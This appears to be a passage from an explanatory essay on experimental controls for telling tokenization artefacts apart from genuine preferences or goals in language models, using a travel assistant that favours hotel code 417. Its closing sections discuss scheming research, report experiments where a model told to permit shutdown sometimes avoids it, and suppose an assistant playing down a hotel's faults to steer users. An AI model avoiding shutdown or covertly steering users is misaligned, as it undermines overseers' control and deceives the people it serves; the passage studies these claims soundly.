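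Adding questions usually reduces the variance of the average score more than adding tokenizations of each question. In Miller's example, having a model answer each question *K* times multiplies that variance by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Repeated tokenizations should show a similar pattern, although the figures will differ.

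Setting the temperature to zero also removes random variation, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose. If the assistant picks 417 in 51% of its answers to a question, it will pick 417 every time at temperature zero. When the answer is short, the experimenter can calculate its probability directly. After re-tokenization the model may write 417 as several tokens, so the calculation should include 4·17, 41·7 and 4·1·7 as well as the single token.

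### What else changes along with the tokens

**Separators** change the string as well as the tokens. The experimenter should try several kinds of separator and also place them where they don't change how the original item is split into tokens, as Singh and Strouse did with misplaced commas. For the hotel codes, this could mean comparing "4-1-7" with "-417-". The matched items need the same separators.

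**Extra tokens** may let the model do more computation. Singh and Strouse thought this unlikely without special training, which was reasonable for the models of the time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested newer models with filler tokens, which carry no useful content. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, adding filler such as a counting sequence before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%.

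Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger gain in DeepSeek V3, which rose from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. This makes sense because a token in these models can use information only from the text before it, so filler before the question can't help process it. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice tests with some kinds of filler, but more than 64 padding tokens severely lowered accuracy in most of the models.

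The best way to control for token count is to re-tokenize without changing the number of tokens, as researchers do when they regroup the digits of a ten-digit number. This is impossible for a code that is already one token. Splitting four three-digit codes into single digits adds eight tokens, so the experimenter could instead keep the canonical tokenization and add eight filler tokens after the question. If the preference for 417 also falls with the filler tokens, the extra tokens may be responsible.

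**Unfamiliar input** lowers performance in general, so the excess effect subtracts the loss on matched items. Varying the number of cuts is a further check. General disruption is an unlikely cause if one cut inside 417 removes the preference while the matched score stays the same, but a plausible one if both fall gradually as the cuts become finer. Ghosh and Jyothi propose training on varied tokenizations as a remedy, but the experimenter would then be testing a different model.

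Testing whether **apparent misspelling** explains the result needs a third version of the prompt, with real typing errors in canonical tokens. For the travel assistant, the errors should be in the words around the hotel codes, because changing a code would make it refer to a different hotel.

**Written reasoning** can undo the re-tokenization, because the model may copy the codes into its reasoning, where 417 is likely to be a single token again. The experimenter should therefore test the model with and without reasoning. This setting can affect a model's tendencies as well as its accuracy. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned first, it behaved like one trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour became steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

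### When the behaviour vanishes

Assistant A's result shows that splitting the codes was enough to remove most of the preference, but the preference may have had several necessary causes. For example, it might occur only when 417 is a single token and the instructions give no reason to prefer any hotel. Clearer instructions would then have removed it too. The experimenter could test this with four versions of the prompt, combining whole or split codes with vague or clear instructions.

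A large excess effect can also occur when unfamiliar tokens disrupt a learned behaviour more than they disrupt understanding, as in the study of refusals by Geh and colleagues. The formula would give a positive excess effect for refusals, but it would be wrong to conclude that refusal is an artefact of tokenization, because models refuse as a result of their safety training.

Splitting other words in the prompt helps to separate these explanations. If the preference for 417 remains after that change but disappears when the code itself is split, the location of the split probably matters. If it disappears in both cases, the preference may be fragile. Rewording the question while keeping canonical tokens would then be a useful test, because a fragile preference should often disappear there too.

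### When the behaviour persists

Assistant B doesn't need to receive 417 as one token to prefer it. Tokenization may still have contributed during training. The model could have learned an association with the single token, and its early layers may rebuild something close to that token from the pieces. Comparing models trained with different tokenizers would test this, but would take much more compute.

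The preference may also come from a bias towards writing the token "417", which the model can still use in its reply after the prompt changes. To check, the experimenter could ask for the hotel's name instead of its code. If the preference disappears, the answer's tokens may be the cause, although a bias towards the number itself would have the same effect.

### From the encoding to a goal

Even if the experimenter could rule out the encoding completely, this wouldn't show that the assistant has a goal. Its training data may have contained the number 417 in many favourable hotel reviews. It may also be unable to compare four hotels before producing its first token, and so give a common answer instead. Giving the code 417 to a different hotel each time would show whether the preference follows the number or the hotel. Letting the assistant write out a comparison before it chooses would test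 the second explanation, though the codes may then reappear as single tokens in what it writes.

Summerfield and colleagues warn against attributing goals to AI models before ruling out simpler explanations. They compare research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers reported impressive examples of signing, but Herbert Terrace's recordings of the chimpanzee Nim showed that trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs.

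One suggested control is to change the story around a behaviour while keeping its structure. In some experiments, a model is told both to complete a task and to allow itself to be shut down, and it sometimes avoids the shutdown. A comparable test could instruct a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model wavered in the same way, conflicting instructions might explain both results without a desire to avoid shutdown.

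They also distinguish a propensity, which is a tendency to do something, from the capability to do it. Evidence that the travel assistant has a goal would have to show a propensity that holds when the goal requires different actions. If its goal were to get people to stay at a certain hotel, it should recommend that hotel under any code, and perhaps play down the hotel's faults or its rivals' advantages. We would not expect this from a model that only favours the number 417.
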